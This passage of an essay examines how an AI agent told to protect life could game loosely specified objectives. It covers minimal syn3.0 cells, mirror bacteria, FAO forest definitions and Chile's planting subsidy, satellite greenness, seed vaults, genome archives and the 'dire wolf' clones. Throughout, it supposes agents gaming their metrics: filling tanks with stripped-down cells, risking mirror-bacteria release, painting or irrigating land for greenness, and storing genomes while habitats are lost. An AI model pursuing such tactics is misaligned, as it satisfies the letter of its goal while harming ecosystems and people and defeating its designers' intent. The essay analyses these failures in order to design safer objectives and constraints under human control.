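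Moosavi thinks all these accounts are wrong to try to derive a good from facts about causes. On her view, calling something a function already assumes that someone or something benefits. A car's function is to carry people because people benefit, so it would have no function without them. A tree's roots would still have a function, because the tree benefits. The same is true of organisms that people make. Researchers built syn3.0 for their own purposes, but its ribosomes would still serve the cell if every researcher disappeared.

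This is the most convincing answer to Basl and Sandler, but an AI couldn't use it as a test. Moosavi concedes that her argument depends on a disputed view of biological functions and can't independently establish which things have interests. A designer would have to tell the agent which things can benefit, which is what the test was supposed to determine. Self-maintenance is easier to measure, so it is the more likely choice for a machine. Both accounts include syn3.0.

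### The cheapest organism that passes

Suppose an agent counts every self-maintaining cell. A syn3.0 cell contains very roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams of carbon, perhaps a thirtieth as much as an *E. coli* cell. The carbon in an average person would make about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ syn3.0 cells.

The agent could probably design a cell that suited its objective better than syn3.0. The makers of syn3.0 kept some genes that a cell can survive without, because losing them slows its growth. An agent that counted the years lived by cells would gain little from growth once its tanks were full. It would drop those genes and design cells that used as little energy as the test allowed.

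The agent could also supply things that a cell would otherwise make for itself. Syn3.0 manages with few genes partly because its broth contains things that many other bacteria make for themselves. SpudCell goes much further and receives its ribosomes as food. If the test put no limit on what counts as food, the agent could supply nearly everything and shrink the cell to a membrane around a gene or two. A designer can prevent this by counting everything the agent supplies toward the resources each organism uses. Making ribosomes outside the cell then doesn't reduce the total, but the agent still fills its tanks with the complete cell that uses the fewest resources.

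Stricter tests have a similar limit, because each new requirement changes which microbe the agent grows without giving it a reason to grow anything larger. For example, if cells had to live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals, the agent could use something like *Prochlorococcus*, an ocean bacterium that does so with fewer than 2,000 genes.

Evolution in a test tube can strip down genetic material in much the same way. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman's group let the RNA of a virus multiply in tubes that already contained the enzyme that copies it, moving a sample to a fresh tube after each short interval. This favoured the strands that were copied fastest. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83% of its length, because it no longer needed the genes for infecting bacteria.

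If the objective counts kinds of life instead of cells, an agent could exploit it differently, by making many slight variants of one bacterium. If twenty of syn3.0's genes each had two interchangeable versions, the agent could build 2²⁰ distinct genomes, or just over a million. Taxonomists have named about two million species in total. They would not accept a million near-identical bacteria as separate species, but the agent only has to satisfy whatever rule its designers wrote.

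The designers might exclude everything that people or machines have made. That would stop the agent from filling tanks with its own inventions, but it would also exclude American chestnuts that researchers have given a wheat gene to help them survive the blight that killed billions of these trees. The designers could instead count made organisms but give the agent credit only for those that would have existed without it. The agent would then get credit for protecting an engineered chestnut but not for filling a tank with minimal cells. However, it would also get no credit for replanting a forest.

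### Mirror-image bacteria

Most of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things almost always use left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms. It would count as alive under autopoiesis, Trifonov's formula and the NASA definition, none of which depends on handedness. The designers of a life objective would presumably agree, so this would not be a false inclusion.

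In December 2024 an international group of 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror-image bacteria. Axios (2024) reported in *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* that they feared the bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recounts that several of the group had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The group published a 299-page technical report with the warning and estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. The evidence is indirect because no mirror organism exists to study, and a mirror bacterium would at first have fewer nutrients it could use. But if the group is right, a release could be irreversible.

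Scientific bodies have since largely agreed. The J. Craig Venter Institute, whose researchers built syn3.0, hosts a statement, *Risks of mirror bacteria*, that recommends against creating them unless compelling new evidence shows they are safe. The statement supports continued research on mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and may make useful drugs. Think Global Health reports that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a declaration after a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly rules out severe risks. In February 2026, the World Health Organization found that mirror life had few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low but called those of self-replicating mirror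 life "extraordinarily high" in a brief published by the United Nations University.

The research organisation RAND has also proposed a strategy for the United States. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises it as requiring prevention before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds.

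### What a sum leaves out

A weighted sum of living things, Σ wᵢnᵢ, contains no such prohibition. Every class that counts as alive has a positive weight, so adding mirror bacteria raises the score unless the agent expects them to cause a larger weighted loss in other classes. Whether it expects that depends partly on what unit is counted.

An agent that measures life by the number of individual organisms might knowingly release mirror bacteria. If they became even a thousandth as numerous as existing bacteria and archaea, they would outnumber all trees, people and the bacteria in people's bodies combined by more than 3,000 to one. The agent would accept the loss of every tree and person, as long as the mirror bacteria added more organisms than the rest of the living world lost.

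An agent that counts biomass would be more careful, because losing a sixth of the world's plants would remove more carbon than all existing bacteria contain. It would still not object to growing mirror bacteria in tanks if it judged a leak unlikely enough.

Suppose an agent that tries to maximize the number of species could make a mirror version of each of the 20,000 or so bacterial species that taxonomists have named, but an escape would destroy all two million named species of ordinary life. If the probability of escape is p, the expected loss is 2,000,000p species and the gain is about 20,000, so the agent goes ahead whenever p is below 1%. Nobody who wanted an AI to protect life would accept a 1% chance of losing nearly all of it.

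Diminishing returns limited the damage from easily made computer programs, but they would make the case of mirror bacteria worse. An agent with a logarithmic score has to put resources into every class on its list, so it would have to make some mirror bacteria if they were on the list.

A penalty for making them would help only while it exceeded the gain. A constraint works differently, because it removes the option before the agent compares scores. Write mᵢ for the number of organisms of kind i that the agent deliberately makes:

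maximise Σ wᵢnᵢ subject to mᵢ = 0 for every self-reproducing kind i that is not on an approved list.

The list should contain kinds that already exist and that people are content to have more of. A list of forbidden kinds would be less safe, since the agent might design something as dangerous as mirror bacteria that nobody had thought to forbid. The approved list would stop the agent from making anything like syn3.0 or the new bacteriophages, some of which could be medically useful, but that is a small loss for an AI whose job is to protect life. The word "deliberately" is needed because almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a new organism, and an agent that had to reduce that chance to zero could do nothing.

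People would also have to control the list. The Asilomar declaration allows for the possibility of evidence that mirror life is safe. If the agent judged that evidence itself, it would have an incentive to find it convincing, because each mirror bacterium it could then make would count toward its objective.

The constraint doesn't settle what the agent should do if someone else makes mirror bacteria. They would count as alive, so the sum would give the agent a reason to oppose sterilising them, as it would have opposed eradicating smallpox. The designers would therefore also need to give unapproved kinds a weight of zero. They would still need the constraint, because the agent might otherwise make mirror bacteria as a means to something it did count.

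## Forests and other ecosystems

Many people who want an AI to protect life are thinking of forests, reefs and grasslands rather than single cells. A designer could count an ecosystem itself as a living thing, or count only the organisms in it and estimate how they are doing from some measurement of the ecosystem, such as its area or greenness.

### Whether the biosphere is alive

In 1974 the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis set out the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life keeps the Earth fit for life. In a passage quoted by Meynell and Lopez in *Gaia*, they proposed that all living organisms can "act as a single entity" to regulate the chemistry of the planet's surface and possibly its climate. Everyone agrees that organisms change the planet, but there is disagreement over whether they regulate it because this keeps the biosphere going or whether the stability is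 a lucky by-product. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, illustrate a by-product with earthworms. Burrowing lets air into the soil, so more kinds of plants grow, but this isn't why worms burrow.

Margulis and Dorion Sagan wrote that the biosphere "is autopoietic in the sense that it maintains itself". Self-maintenance is only part of the definition of autopoiesis, which also requires a system to make its own boundary. Organisms produce much of the gas in the atmosphere, but gravity holds it in place, and a forest has nothing like a membrane. Margulis also insisted that Gaia "is not an organism". Clarke (2019), in *Margulis, Autopoiesis, Gaia*, reconciles the two statements by treating Gaia as a self-producing system that arises from living things but is not itself alive.

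The biosphere is harder to count as alive under definitions that require reproduction or evolution. Richard Dawkins argued in 1982 that animals regulate their bodies well because ancestors with better regulation left more offspring. For the Earth to have evolved in the same way, there would have to be many rival biospheres, most of them dead, and the successful ones would have to seed copies of themselves on other planets.

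Forests don't escape this objection, even though there are many of them and new ones grow. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, the biochemist Ford Doolittle (2025) argues that an ecosystem has "too many parents", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A child resembles its two parents more than it resembles most strangers. But the oaks, beetles and fungi in a new wood may each have come from a different older wood, so the new wood need not resemble any one of them, and natural selection has no line of descent to act on.

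In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, Doolittle argues that selection can act on persistence instead of reproduction. He imagines a number of things that never reproduce and that die out at random times. Some happen to acquire a change that makes them harder to destroy. By the time only a few are left, the survivors have probably acquired such a change, and the extra time gives them a better chance of acquiring another. He applies this to clades. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. It can't have offspring, because any offspring would be part of it, but it can outlast other clades. It is more likely to do so if it contains many widespread species that recycle one another's nutrients. All known life is one clade, and its founder presumably had rivals whose descendants died out.

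Hermida and Okasha accept that survival alone can be a form of natural selection when there is a population to select from, but they deny that this saves the Gaia hypothesis. Any rival clades on Earth must have disappeared very early, before most of the traits the hypothesis is meant to explain had evolved, and since then there has been only one biosphere. Nobody can tell selection from luck in a single case, just as nobody can tell from one toss whether a coin is biased. This seems right about the biosphere as a whole, though it leaves room for selection among the clades within it.

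Some supporters of Gaia, such as Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, argue that planetary regulation has to be consistent with natural selection but doesn't have to be explained by it, just as nobody predicts the weather from quantum mechanics. They point to simulations in which evolving microbes begin to recycle nutrients without being programmed to. This is a good defence of Gaia as earth science, but it doesn't help an AI designer whose definition of life requires Darwinian evolution, as NASA's does.

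A designer's test for life could count persistence as a kind of evolution, but many things besides the biosphere would then pass. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, for example, so the proportion of hard pebbles rises. Doolittle's model also requires the survivors to keep acquiring protective changes. Unless the test includes that requirement, an optimiser could satisfy it with hard pebbles.

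Counting biospheres would also be a poor way to protect the Earth's. An agent would score one point for the Earth whether the planet had rainforests or only pond scum, and it could score more by making new biospheres. A sealed jar of soil, moss and microbes can recycle its own air and water for years, so the agent might make large numbers of jars. Requiring a minimum size would only lead it to make bigger ones. Even an agent that cared about the Earth's self-regulation in particular could neglect most of what people want to save because, as Meynell and Lopez observe, the vast majority of large organisms do little in the Gaian system beyond transforming chemicals.

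### When organisms and systems conflict

Goats that people brought to the Galápagos Islands stripped the vegetation that giant tortoises depend on. Between 1997 and 2006, conservation teams killed roughly 150,000 goats on two of the islands, many from helicopters. The cull is justified under Aldo Leopold's land ethic, which judges an action by its effect on the whole community of living things, but not under an objective that protects each animal for its own sake.

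The same two objectives conflict over predators and invasive species. A wolf kills perhaps fifteen or twenty deer a year, so an agent protecting individual mammals would have reason to remove wolves, or to keep them in pens and feed them something else. An agent protecting ecosystems would release wolves where deer were eating every young tree. New Zealand traps stoats because they eat the chicks of flightless birds. An agent protecting individual animals could approve of this only if the traps saved more animals than they killed, or more valuable ones.

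An agent that counted all organisms equally would probably support the goat cull because each goat eats a great many seedlings. That is the wrong reason, since it would also count against tortoises, which eat seedlings too.

A worse problem with valuing only the system is that humans disturb ecosystems more than goats do. The philosopher Tom Regan called this kind of ethics "environmental fascism" because it seemed to allow sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole. J. Baird Callicott, who defends Leopold, answers that duties to the land add to older duties to people rather than replace them. Human readers can be trusted to understand this, but an AI's designer would have to write the older duties into the objective, most safely as constraints that no gain to an ecosystem could outweigh.

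### The definition of a forest

The best evidence of how an optimiser would treat an ecosystem's boundary comes from people paid to plant trees. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) defines a forest as land of more than 0.5 hectares with trees higher than 5 metres and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. UNEP's *Forest* gives the same definition, which also includes land whose trees could reach these thresholds where they stand and excludes land used mainly for agriculture or urban purposes.

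A plantation of a single imported pine species meets the definition of a forest. It still does just after loggers have cleared and replanted it, because the seedlings can grow to 5 metres. Half a hectare of gravel with ten trees could also meet the definition if each tree's crown were 8 metres across. Each crown would cover about 50 square metres, so together they would cover the required 10% of the ground.

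Countries define forests differently. According to Scroll.in's *India moves up to ninth place globally in total forest area*, India counts as forest any area of more than one hectare with a canopy density of at least 10%. Its forest surveys include orchards and palm groves that meet the threshold.

The definition of forest matters because an agent scored on total forest area could make up for each hectare of lost rainforest with a hectare of planted pine. Forests cover 4.14 billion hectares, or 32% of the world's land, according to the FAO figures in UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows forests remain under pressure FAO report shows*. Of this, 3.83 billion hectares regenerated naturally, and DevelopmentAid's *Global deforestation slows but forests remain under pressure, FAO says* puts the loss of such forest since 1990 at 324 million hectares. Planted forest is still expanding, though more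 slowly than before, according to Global Landscapes Forum's *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025*.

### Chile's tree subsidies

Under Decree Law 701, Chile ran one of the world's longest tree-planting subsidies, paying landowners 75% of the cost of planting from 1974 to 2012. The law included some prohibitions on using the money where native forest had stood, but officials enforced them weakly. Some landowners got around them by turning native forest into farmland for a while, then planting it with subsidised trees.

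In 2020, Robert Heilmayr, Cristian Echeverría and Eric Lambin estimated the effects of Chile's planting subsidy. They laid a grid of points one kilometre apart over central and southern Chile and used satellite maps to see how the land at each point changed between 1986 and 2011. They used these changes to estimate how strongly landowners respond to the profits from plantations, farming and native forest. They then simulated the period 1,000 times under each of three policies: the subsidy as Chile ran it, no subsidy, and a subsidy that never paid for planting on native forest.

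Over the whole period, plantations doubled in area, growing by about 1.27 million hectares, while native forest shrank by about 260,000 hectares, or 13%. A count of all tree-covered land would therefore have shown a gain of about a million hectares. In the simulations, the subsidy accounted for only about 3% of the plantation growth and 5% of the native forest loss, because plantations were profitable without it.

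| Effect compared with no subsidy | Subsidy as run | Subsidy with perfect enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Plantations (hectares) | +42,000 | +29,000 |
| Native forest (hectares) | −12,000 | −1,700 |
| All tree cover (hectares) | +29,000 | +28,000 |
| Carbon in vegetation above ground (tonnes) | −46,000 | +573,000 |
| Average local species richness (standard deviations) | −0.0016 | −0.0004 |

The two versions of the subsidy add almost the same amount of tree cover, so an agent scored on tree cover would score about the same whether or not the rule was enforced, even though enforcement makes a large difference to carbon and species. The estimated carbon loss under the actual subsidy is within the margin of error of 87,000 tonnes either way, so it could be zero, but even zero is a failure for a programme of this kind. UC Santa Barbara's *Forgetting the Forest for the Trees* explains that native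 forests in Chile hold more carbon and more species than plantations. The researchers estimate that a native site has 14 to 41% more species of vascular plants, the group that includes trees, ferns and flowering plants.

The figures depend on a model of what landowners would have done without the subsidy. They exclude the subsidy's first twelve years, for which land-use data are scarce, so they may miss some of its effect.

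California's carbon-credit programme gives credits to forest owners whose land holds more carbon than the regional average, and companies buy the credits to offset some of their emissions. Some regions combine very different kinds of forest, so an owner can enrol naturally dense fir forest where dry, open pine forest lowers the average, and earn credits without changing anything. In 2022 Grayson Badgley and colleagues compared projects with forests of similar types and estimated that 29% of the credits they examined, representing 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, were excess.

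Landowners in Chile and California had to use ordinary means to find places where they could follow the rule without serving its purpose, and most had limited time to look. An AI could search every parcel of land on Earth for such places.

### Biomass, greenness and species counts

An agent scored on biomass would plant the fastest-growing trees that last. In the Valdivian rainforest of southern Chile, native forest holds 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, while nearby plantations average 37, so the agent would leave the rainforest alone. Farther north, around Valparaíso, intensively managed plantations hold more carbon than the native woodland, so the agent would replace the woodland with plantations. It would also plant trees on savannas and put out natural fires.

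Animals would add very little to the score. All the world's wild mammals contain an estimated 0.007 billion tonnes of carbon, less than 0.002% of what plants contain, according to the 2018 biomass census. Because elephants knock down trees, the agent would score higher without them.

Greenness is easier to measure from space. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, which people can't see. A common satellite index uses the difference:

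greenness = (N − R)/(N + R),

where N is the share of near-infrared light that the ground reflects and R is the share of red light. With typical values for dense leaves, N = 0.50 and R = 0.05, the index is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Dry soil with N = 0.30 and R = 0.20 scores 0.20. Once leaves hide the ground, more of them add little, so an irrigated field of maize in full growth can score about as high as a rainforest.

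An agent would therefore water deserts, fertilise crops and replace trees that lose their leaves in winter with evergreens. Farming has already had a similar effect without an AI in India, where Chi Chen and colleagues found in 2019 that croplands accounted for 82% of the increase in green leaf area since 2000. Paint would be cheaper. Ordinary green paint reflects too little near-infrared light to work well, but armies have long used camouflage pigments that imitate leaves in both visible and near-infrared light.

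Scoring the agent on the number of species would stop it from planting one kind of pine everywhere, but the result depends on the area over which it counts. New Zealand has roughly 2,000 native plant species and about as many introduced ones that now grow wild, so an agent scored on the number of plant species in New Zealand would count these introductions as a large gain. Introducing them would add nothing to a worldwide count, but the agent would then need to keep only a small population of each species, or perhaps only frozen cells if stored species counted.

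### Combining the measures

Multiplying the three scores would prevent the agent from letting any of them fall to zero. But the agent could still plant evergreens on 99% of the land to supply the biomass and greenness, and put a botanical garden and a zoo on the rest to supply the species.

Heilmayr and his colleagues used a measure that resists this. They took the average species richness of each type of land, αₕ, and weighted it by the share of the area which that type covers, γₕ:

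α = Σ γₕαₕ.

A garden on 1% of the land then contributes only 1% of the total. This works well for comparing policies, as the researchers intended. As an objective, it has the same weakness as the weighted sum of living things, because the agent gains by converting all land to whichever type has the highest average. Suppose a typical plot of forest has 40 plant species and one of bog has 10. Draining the bog and planting a mixed forest would raise the score, even if some of the bog's ten species lived nowhere else.

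If the objective gave diminishing returns for each type of land, the agent would preserve some bog, provided that people rather than the agent decided what counted as a separate type. The agent could still raise its score by destroying things the objective does not measure, such as old trees, deep soil or migration routes.

A ban on converting native ecosystems would protect many unmeasured features, because it would keep the whole ecosystem in place. In the Chilean simulations, perfect enforcement removed 78% of the subsidy's damage to species richness. Some damage remained because plantations occupied scrub and farmland where native forest would otherwise have grown back. The ban would also need a fixed cutoff date, so that nobody could clear a forest first and then call it farmland. The European Union's deforestation law, for example, excludes timber, soya and several other products if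 they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020.

Ecosystems change by themselves. Lakes fill with silt and become marshes, and forests spread into abandoned fields. An agent that had to keep every ecosystem as it was on a certain date would dredge the lakes and cut down the saplings. If the designer allows natural change, the agent has to distinguish it from change that the agent could have caused indirectly, for example by letting a river run dry upstream.

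## Seed vaults, frozen cells and stored genomes

Conservationists already store seeds, frozen cells and DNA sequences. If an agent's objective to prevent extinctions is carelessly written, the agent could satisfy it by storing any of these, without keeping any member of the species growing.

A living population feeds, breeds and evolves. Dormant material, such as a dry seed or a frozen embryo, does almost nothing but can start living again in the right conditions. A genome record describes an organism's DNA, usually in a computer file, and contains no biological material.

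### Whether dormant things are alive

| | Living population | Dry seed or frozen embryo | Genome file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopoiesis | Yes | Not while dormant | No |
| Self-reproduction with variation | Yes | Not while dormant | No: computers copy it, normally without variation |
| NASA definition | Yes | Depends on whether it must sustain itself now or only later | No: it isn't a chemical system |
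| Concept learned from examples | Yes | Depends on the labels | Probably not |

The answers about seeds are awkward, because gardeners distinguish live seeds from dead ones. In 2005, a date seed about 2,000 years old from the ruins of Masada in Israel sprouted and grew into a palm. It would be odd to say that the seed had died in Roman times and come back to life.

If an AI's objective excluded dormant things, it would misjudge deserts, where many plants survive long droughts only as seeds in the soil. The AI would record an extinction whenever the last plants withered, and it would have no reason to protect the ground where the seeds lay. It would also have a reason to sow every stored seed at once, because seeds would count only after they sprouted, and one bad season could then destroy the whole stock.

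If an AI's objective counts dormant things as fully alive, storing them is the easiest way to raise its score. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen, keeps duplicate seeds from other collections at −18°C. A delivery in June 2026 brought it to 1,401,285 samples, according to G4Food's *Depozitul Global de Semințe a depășit 1,4 milioane de mostre*. At about 500 seeds per sample, that is some 700 million seeds. If they were all wheat, planting them would take roughly 280 hectares, while the vault's storage halls cover about a tenth of a hectare. An agent that counted each seed as a living plant would therefore replace farmland with cold storage.

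A designer might count whatever could live again under suitable conditions, but would then have to decide how much help those conditions may include. A wheat seed needs damp soil. A frozen rhinoceros embryo needs a female rhinoceros to carry it. A frozen skin cell needs an egg from the same or a related species, a surrogate mother and a skilled laboratory. A genome file needs all of that and someone to build the DNA, which biologists have done for whole viruses and bacteria but not yet for any animal or plant. A test that sets no limit on help therefore includes the file. (Pausing a software emulation of a brain raises a similar question.)

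### What a complete archive would cost

The Earth BioGenome Project is an international effort to sequence every named species of animal, plant, fungus and other organism whose cells have a nucleus, about 1.7 million species by its count. Suppose their genomes average one billion bases, or DNA letters. There are four letters, so each takes two bits to store:

1.7 × 10⁶ species × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits = 3.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

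Eight bits make a byte, so the archive needs 4.25 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 425 terabytes. Large hard disks cost very roughly $15 to $25 per terabyte, so the disks would cost about $6,400 to $10,600.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Goal D* gives the shortfall in biodiversity funding as $700 billion a year, or about $22,000 a second. The disks cost less than half a second of that shortfall. The OECD's *Finance and investment for biodiversity* estimates actual spending at $78 to 91 billion a year. When governments met in Yerevan in October 2026 to review their biodiversity targets, the organisers counted a little over $1.8 billion in new finance, according to The Straits Times' *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action*.

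If a stored genome counts as keeping a species, an agent scored on "no species lost" will store genomes on disk. After that, keeping a rainforest adds nothing to its score, and the agent can use the land for its other tasks.

Sequencing would cost far more than storage. The Earth BioGenome Project has estimated its total cost at $4 billion to $5 billion, which is less than three days of the shortfall. One genome per species would miss the differences between individuals. Fifty per species would fill 21,250 terabytes, but at $25 per terabyte the disks would cost only about $530,000.

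Companies can already use genetic sequences from wild species without paying to keep those species alive. The Cali Fund, set up under the biodiversity convention, asks companies that profit from such data to contribute and aims to raise at least $1 billion a year. Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* quotes the conservation group WWF as saying that pledges totaled only $10,000 when the Yerevan meeting closed.

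### Regrowing the seeds from Aleppo

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) provides the best evidence of what it takes to use an archive. It kept 141,052 samples of wheat, barley, chickpeas and other crops near Aleppo, Syria, and began sending duplicates to Svalbard in 2008. After war broke out, its remaining staff hurried to send more. Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020) reports that 83% of the collection reached the vault. Because there were further copies elsewhere, ICARDA permanently lost only 1,657 samples.

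ICARDA withdrew all 116,476 of its duplicate seed samples from Svalbard in 2015, 2017 and 2019 and shipped them to Lebanon and Morocco. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019) relays reports that the seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well. A packet of a few hundred seeds can't supply plant breeders for long, so ICARDA had to grow each sample to produce more. It has regrown over 30,000 samples a year since 2016, and by October 2019 it had sent 71,229 back to the vault. In 2020 Crop Trust expected the work to last until at least 2030.

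ICARDA therefore needed fields in suitable climates, trained staff, two host countries and about fifteen years of funding, none of which a vault can provide. *A Critical Review of the Current Global Ex Situ Conservation System* reports that wild relatives of crops are especially hard to regrow because many cross-pollinate, produce few seeds and scatter them when ripe. It adds that many genebanks have large backlogs of samples to regrow and risk losing material as seeds lose viability. An agent scored on the number of samples in a catalogue would have no reason to clear the backlog, because dead seeds would still count towards its score.

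Genebanks can also fail suddenly. *Genebanks at Risk* reports that Thailand's national genebank lost some of its 20,000 unique rice samples when it flooded in 2011.

### Species that resist storage

Wheat and barley are easy to store in seed banks because their seeds tolerate drying. The seeds of many trees die if they dry out, so an ordinary seed bank can't store them. A statistical model of which seeds behave this way suggests that 36% of critically endangered plant species can't be stored in seed banks (reported in Gaworecki 2018, *More than one third of critically endangered plants cannot be conserved*). For all tree species, the figure is 33%, according to Kew's *New techniques needed to conserve seeds of many threatened species*. The kauri, a giant conifer from New Zealand, is an intermediate case because its seeds can be frozen but don't last beyond ten years, according to the Science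 Media Centre.

For many of these plants, the alternative is to cut the embryo out of the seed and freeze it quickly in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. *Plant Diversity Conservation Challenges and Prospects* points out that no single method works for every species, so one that succeeds with one species may fail with another.

Frozen embryos are a last resort for the northern white rhinoceros. Only two of these rhinos are alive, both female, and neither can breed naturally. The BioRescue consortium fertilises eggs from one of them, Fatu, with frozen sperm from dead males and transfers the embryos to southern white rhinos. A new embryo brought the total to 39 at the start of 2026, according to AGI's *Una speranza per il rinoceronte bianco e viene da un embrione* (2026), but none of the six transfers by then had led to a long-term pregnancy. Ekolist.cz's *Vědci vytvořili další embryo ohrožených nosorožců,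 mají dvě náhradní matky* reports that in 2023 the team used a southern white embryo to achieve the first rhino pregnancy from a laboratory-made embryo, although the surrogate mother later died of an unrelated infection. It also gives some grounds for hope by noting that human fertility doctors needed more than 100 attempts before their first success.

If an objective counted frozen embryos as individuals, the northern white rhino would appear to be recovering strongly, with dozens of animals instead of two. The last calf born was Fatu, in 2000. All the embryos come from her eggs, so any calves would be siblings or half-siblings. BioRescue is trying to make eggs from stem cells partly so that future calves would be less closely related.

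Frozen cells have worked better when a species still had a living population for clones to breed with. In 1988 conservationists froze cells from a black-footed ferret named Willa, who has no living descendants except through cloning. One clone of Willa was born in 2020, and another had kits in 2024. This brought new genetic variation into a species whose other members all descend from seven animals. The bucardo, a Spanish wild goat, was already extinct when researchers cloned one from frozen cells. The clone died within minutes of birth, as Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started* recounts. Even a healthy clone would have had no other bucardo to mate with.

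Stored cells also do not preserve what animals learn from one another. Young whooping cranes learn their migration route by following older birds. When conservationists brought the species back to the eastern United States, pilots in ultralight aircraft had to lead the first young cranes south.

### The animals presented as dire wolves

In April 2025 the Texas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out around 12,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 changes at 14 places in the DNA of grey wolf cells, cloned the cells and used dogs as surrogate mothers. Three pups survived. Scientific American reports that 15 of the changes match sequences found in dire wolves, and that the two species' genomes differ by about 12 million letters. If each of the 15 changed a single letter, they removed about one in every 800,000 of those differences.

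The Canid Specialist Group, which advises the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) on wild members of the dog family, rejected the claim eleven days later. *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) concludes that the three animals are neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. A proxy is a stand-in for an extinct species, and it must meet the IUCN's principles for conservation benefit. The group saw no evidence that the pups differ from grey wolves in the relevant traits, and noted that mammoths and giant ground sloths, which dire wolves hunted, are extinct.

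Colossal calls its achievement "functional de-extinction", which it defines as making an organism that resembles an extinct species and is genetically similar to it, with some of its core genes restored. The company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, described the animals as "grey wolves with 20 edits" in an interview quoted in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*. People mostly agree on what Colossal made but disagree widely about whether it counts as de-extinction.

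Colossal announced two more pups on 1 December 2026. The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026) called them the "first species resurrected after extinction" in its headline. According to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026), the five animals come from the DNA of two male grey wolves, and the only one with female anatomy has no working ovaries, so they can't breed with each other. The company hopes eventually to have a population that can. It doesn't plan to release them.

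An agent using Colossal's standard could count the dire wolf as saved. The standard poses a greater danger to species that are still alive. If twenty edits to a close relative can bring a species back, hardly any extinction is permanent, and the agent has little reason to prevent one. For example, it could let the red wolf die out and plan to recreate it later by editing coyotes.

### The case for archives

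Conservation biologists still want more archives. Seed banks hold a large amount of genetic material in a small space at fairly low cost, and they keep a stock of plants for restoring habitats later (Philpott, Pence and Coffey, 2022, *Building capacity in the conservation of exceptional plant species*). Crop Trust reports in *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from seed vault* (2017) that it contributed just over $75,000 to the 2015 and 2017 shipments in the ICARDA rescue, or less than a dollar for each sample withdrawn. Regrowing the seeds cost extra.

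Ukraine is now taking the same precaution. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reports that the country sent 773 samples to Svalbard in 2026, its first deposit since Russia's full-scale invasion. The vault now holds copies of about a tenth of Ukraine's national collection.

The dire wolf project may also help living wolves. Colossal used the same cloning method on four animals with red wolf ancestry, and estimates that this could increase the genetic diversity of the captive red wolf population by 25%. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group agrees that gene editing might one day help small, inbred populations. But it objects to presenting the technology as a ready-made solution, because people who think extinction is reversible may see less need to protect living wolves.

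Suppose a plant has a 20% chance of dying out in the wild this century, and stored seeds would bring it back in 30% of those cases. Storing seeds cuts the chance of permanent loss from 20% to 14%. Protecting the plant's habitat well enough to halve the risk of it dying out in the wild cuts the chance of permanent loss to 10%, and doing both cuts it to 7%. Storing seeds may well reduce the risk more per dollar, so an agent with a sensible objective would start there, but it should then protect the habitat too.

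### How much credit to give stored material

A designer could give a living population a score of 1 and stored material a score of r, its probability of restoration. Genomes stored on disks would score almost nothing. If r is 0.3, the agent gains 0.7 by keeping the species alive in the wild rather than only in storage, so most of the incentive to do so remains.

This depends on an honest estimate of r, and the evidence is often thin. Six failed rhino transfers are consistent with any success rate from zero to about 39% per transfer, since even at 39%, six transfers in a row would all fail about one time in twenty. An agent estimating r for itself would have a reason to choose the most optimistic figure and to prefer Colossal's idea of restoration to the IUCN's, so people would have to set both the estimate and the standard.

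Better technology would weaken the incentive even if the estimates were honest. At r = 0.95, the agent gains only 0.05 by keeping a species alive outside the freezer. Restoring a species would gain it just as little and would be expensive, so the agent might leave every archived species in storage. The true probability of restoration would then be close to zero, because the agent would not try to restore any of them.

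Another fix is to give the agent credit for stored material only while a wild population exists. The agent then can't gain by storing samples from a forest and letting the forest be destroyed, because it would lose the credit for the samples too. But the credit disappears when the archive is most needed. There are no wild northern white rhinos, so the agent would have no reason to keep their embryos frozen. Under a similar rule for captive animals, it would have had no reason to keep Przewalski's horse, which disappeared from the wild in the 1960s and lives in Mongolia again only because zoos had kept some.

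A better objective scores only living populations, over a long period, and gives stored material no credit of its own. The agent would then keep seeds for the same reason people do, because they make permanent loss less likely. The period must be long enough to include the benefits of restoration, since an agent scored over five years would have had little reason to attempt a rescue like ICARDA's.

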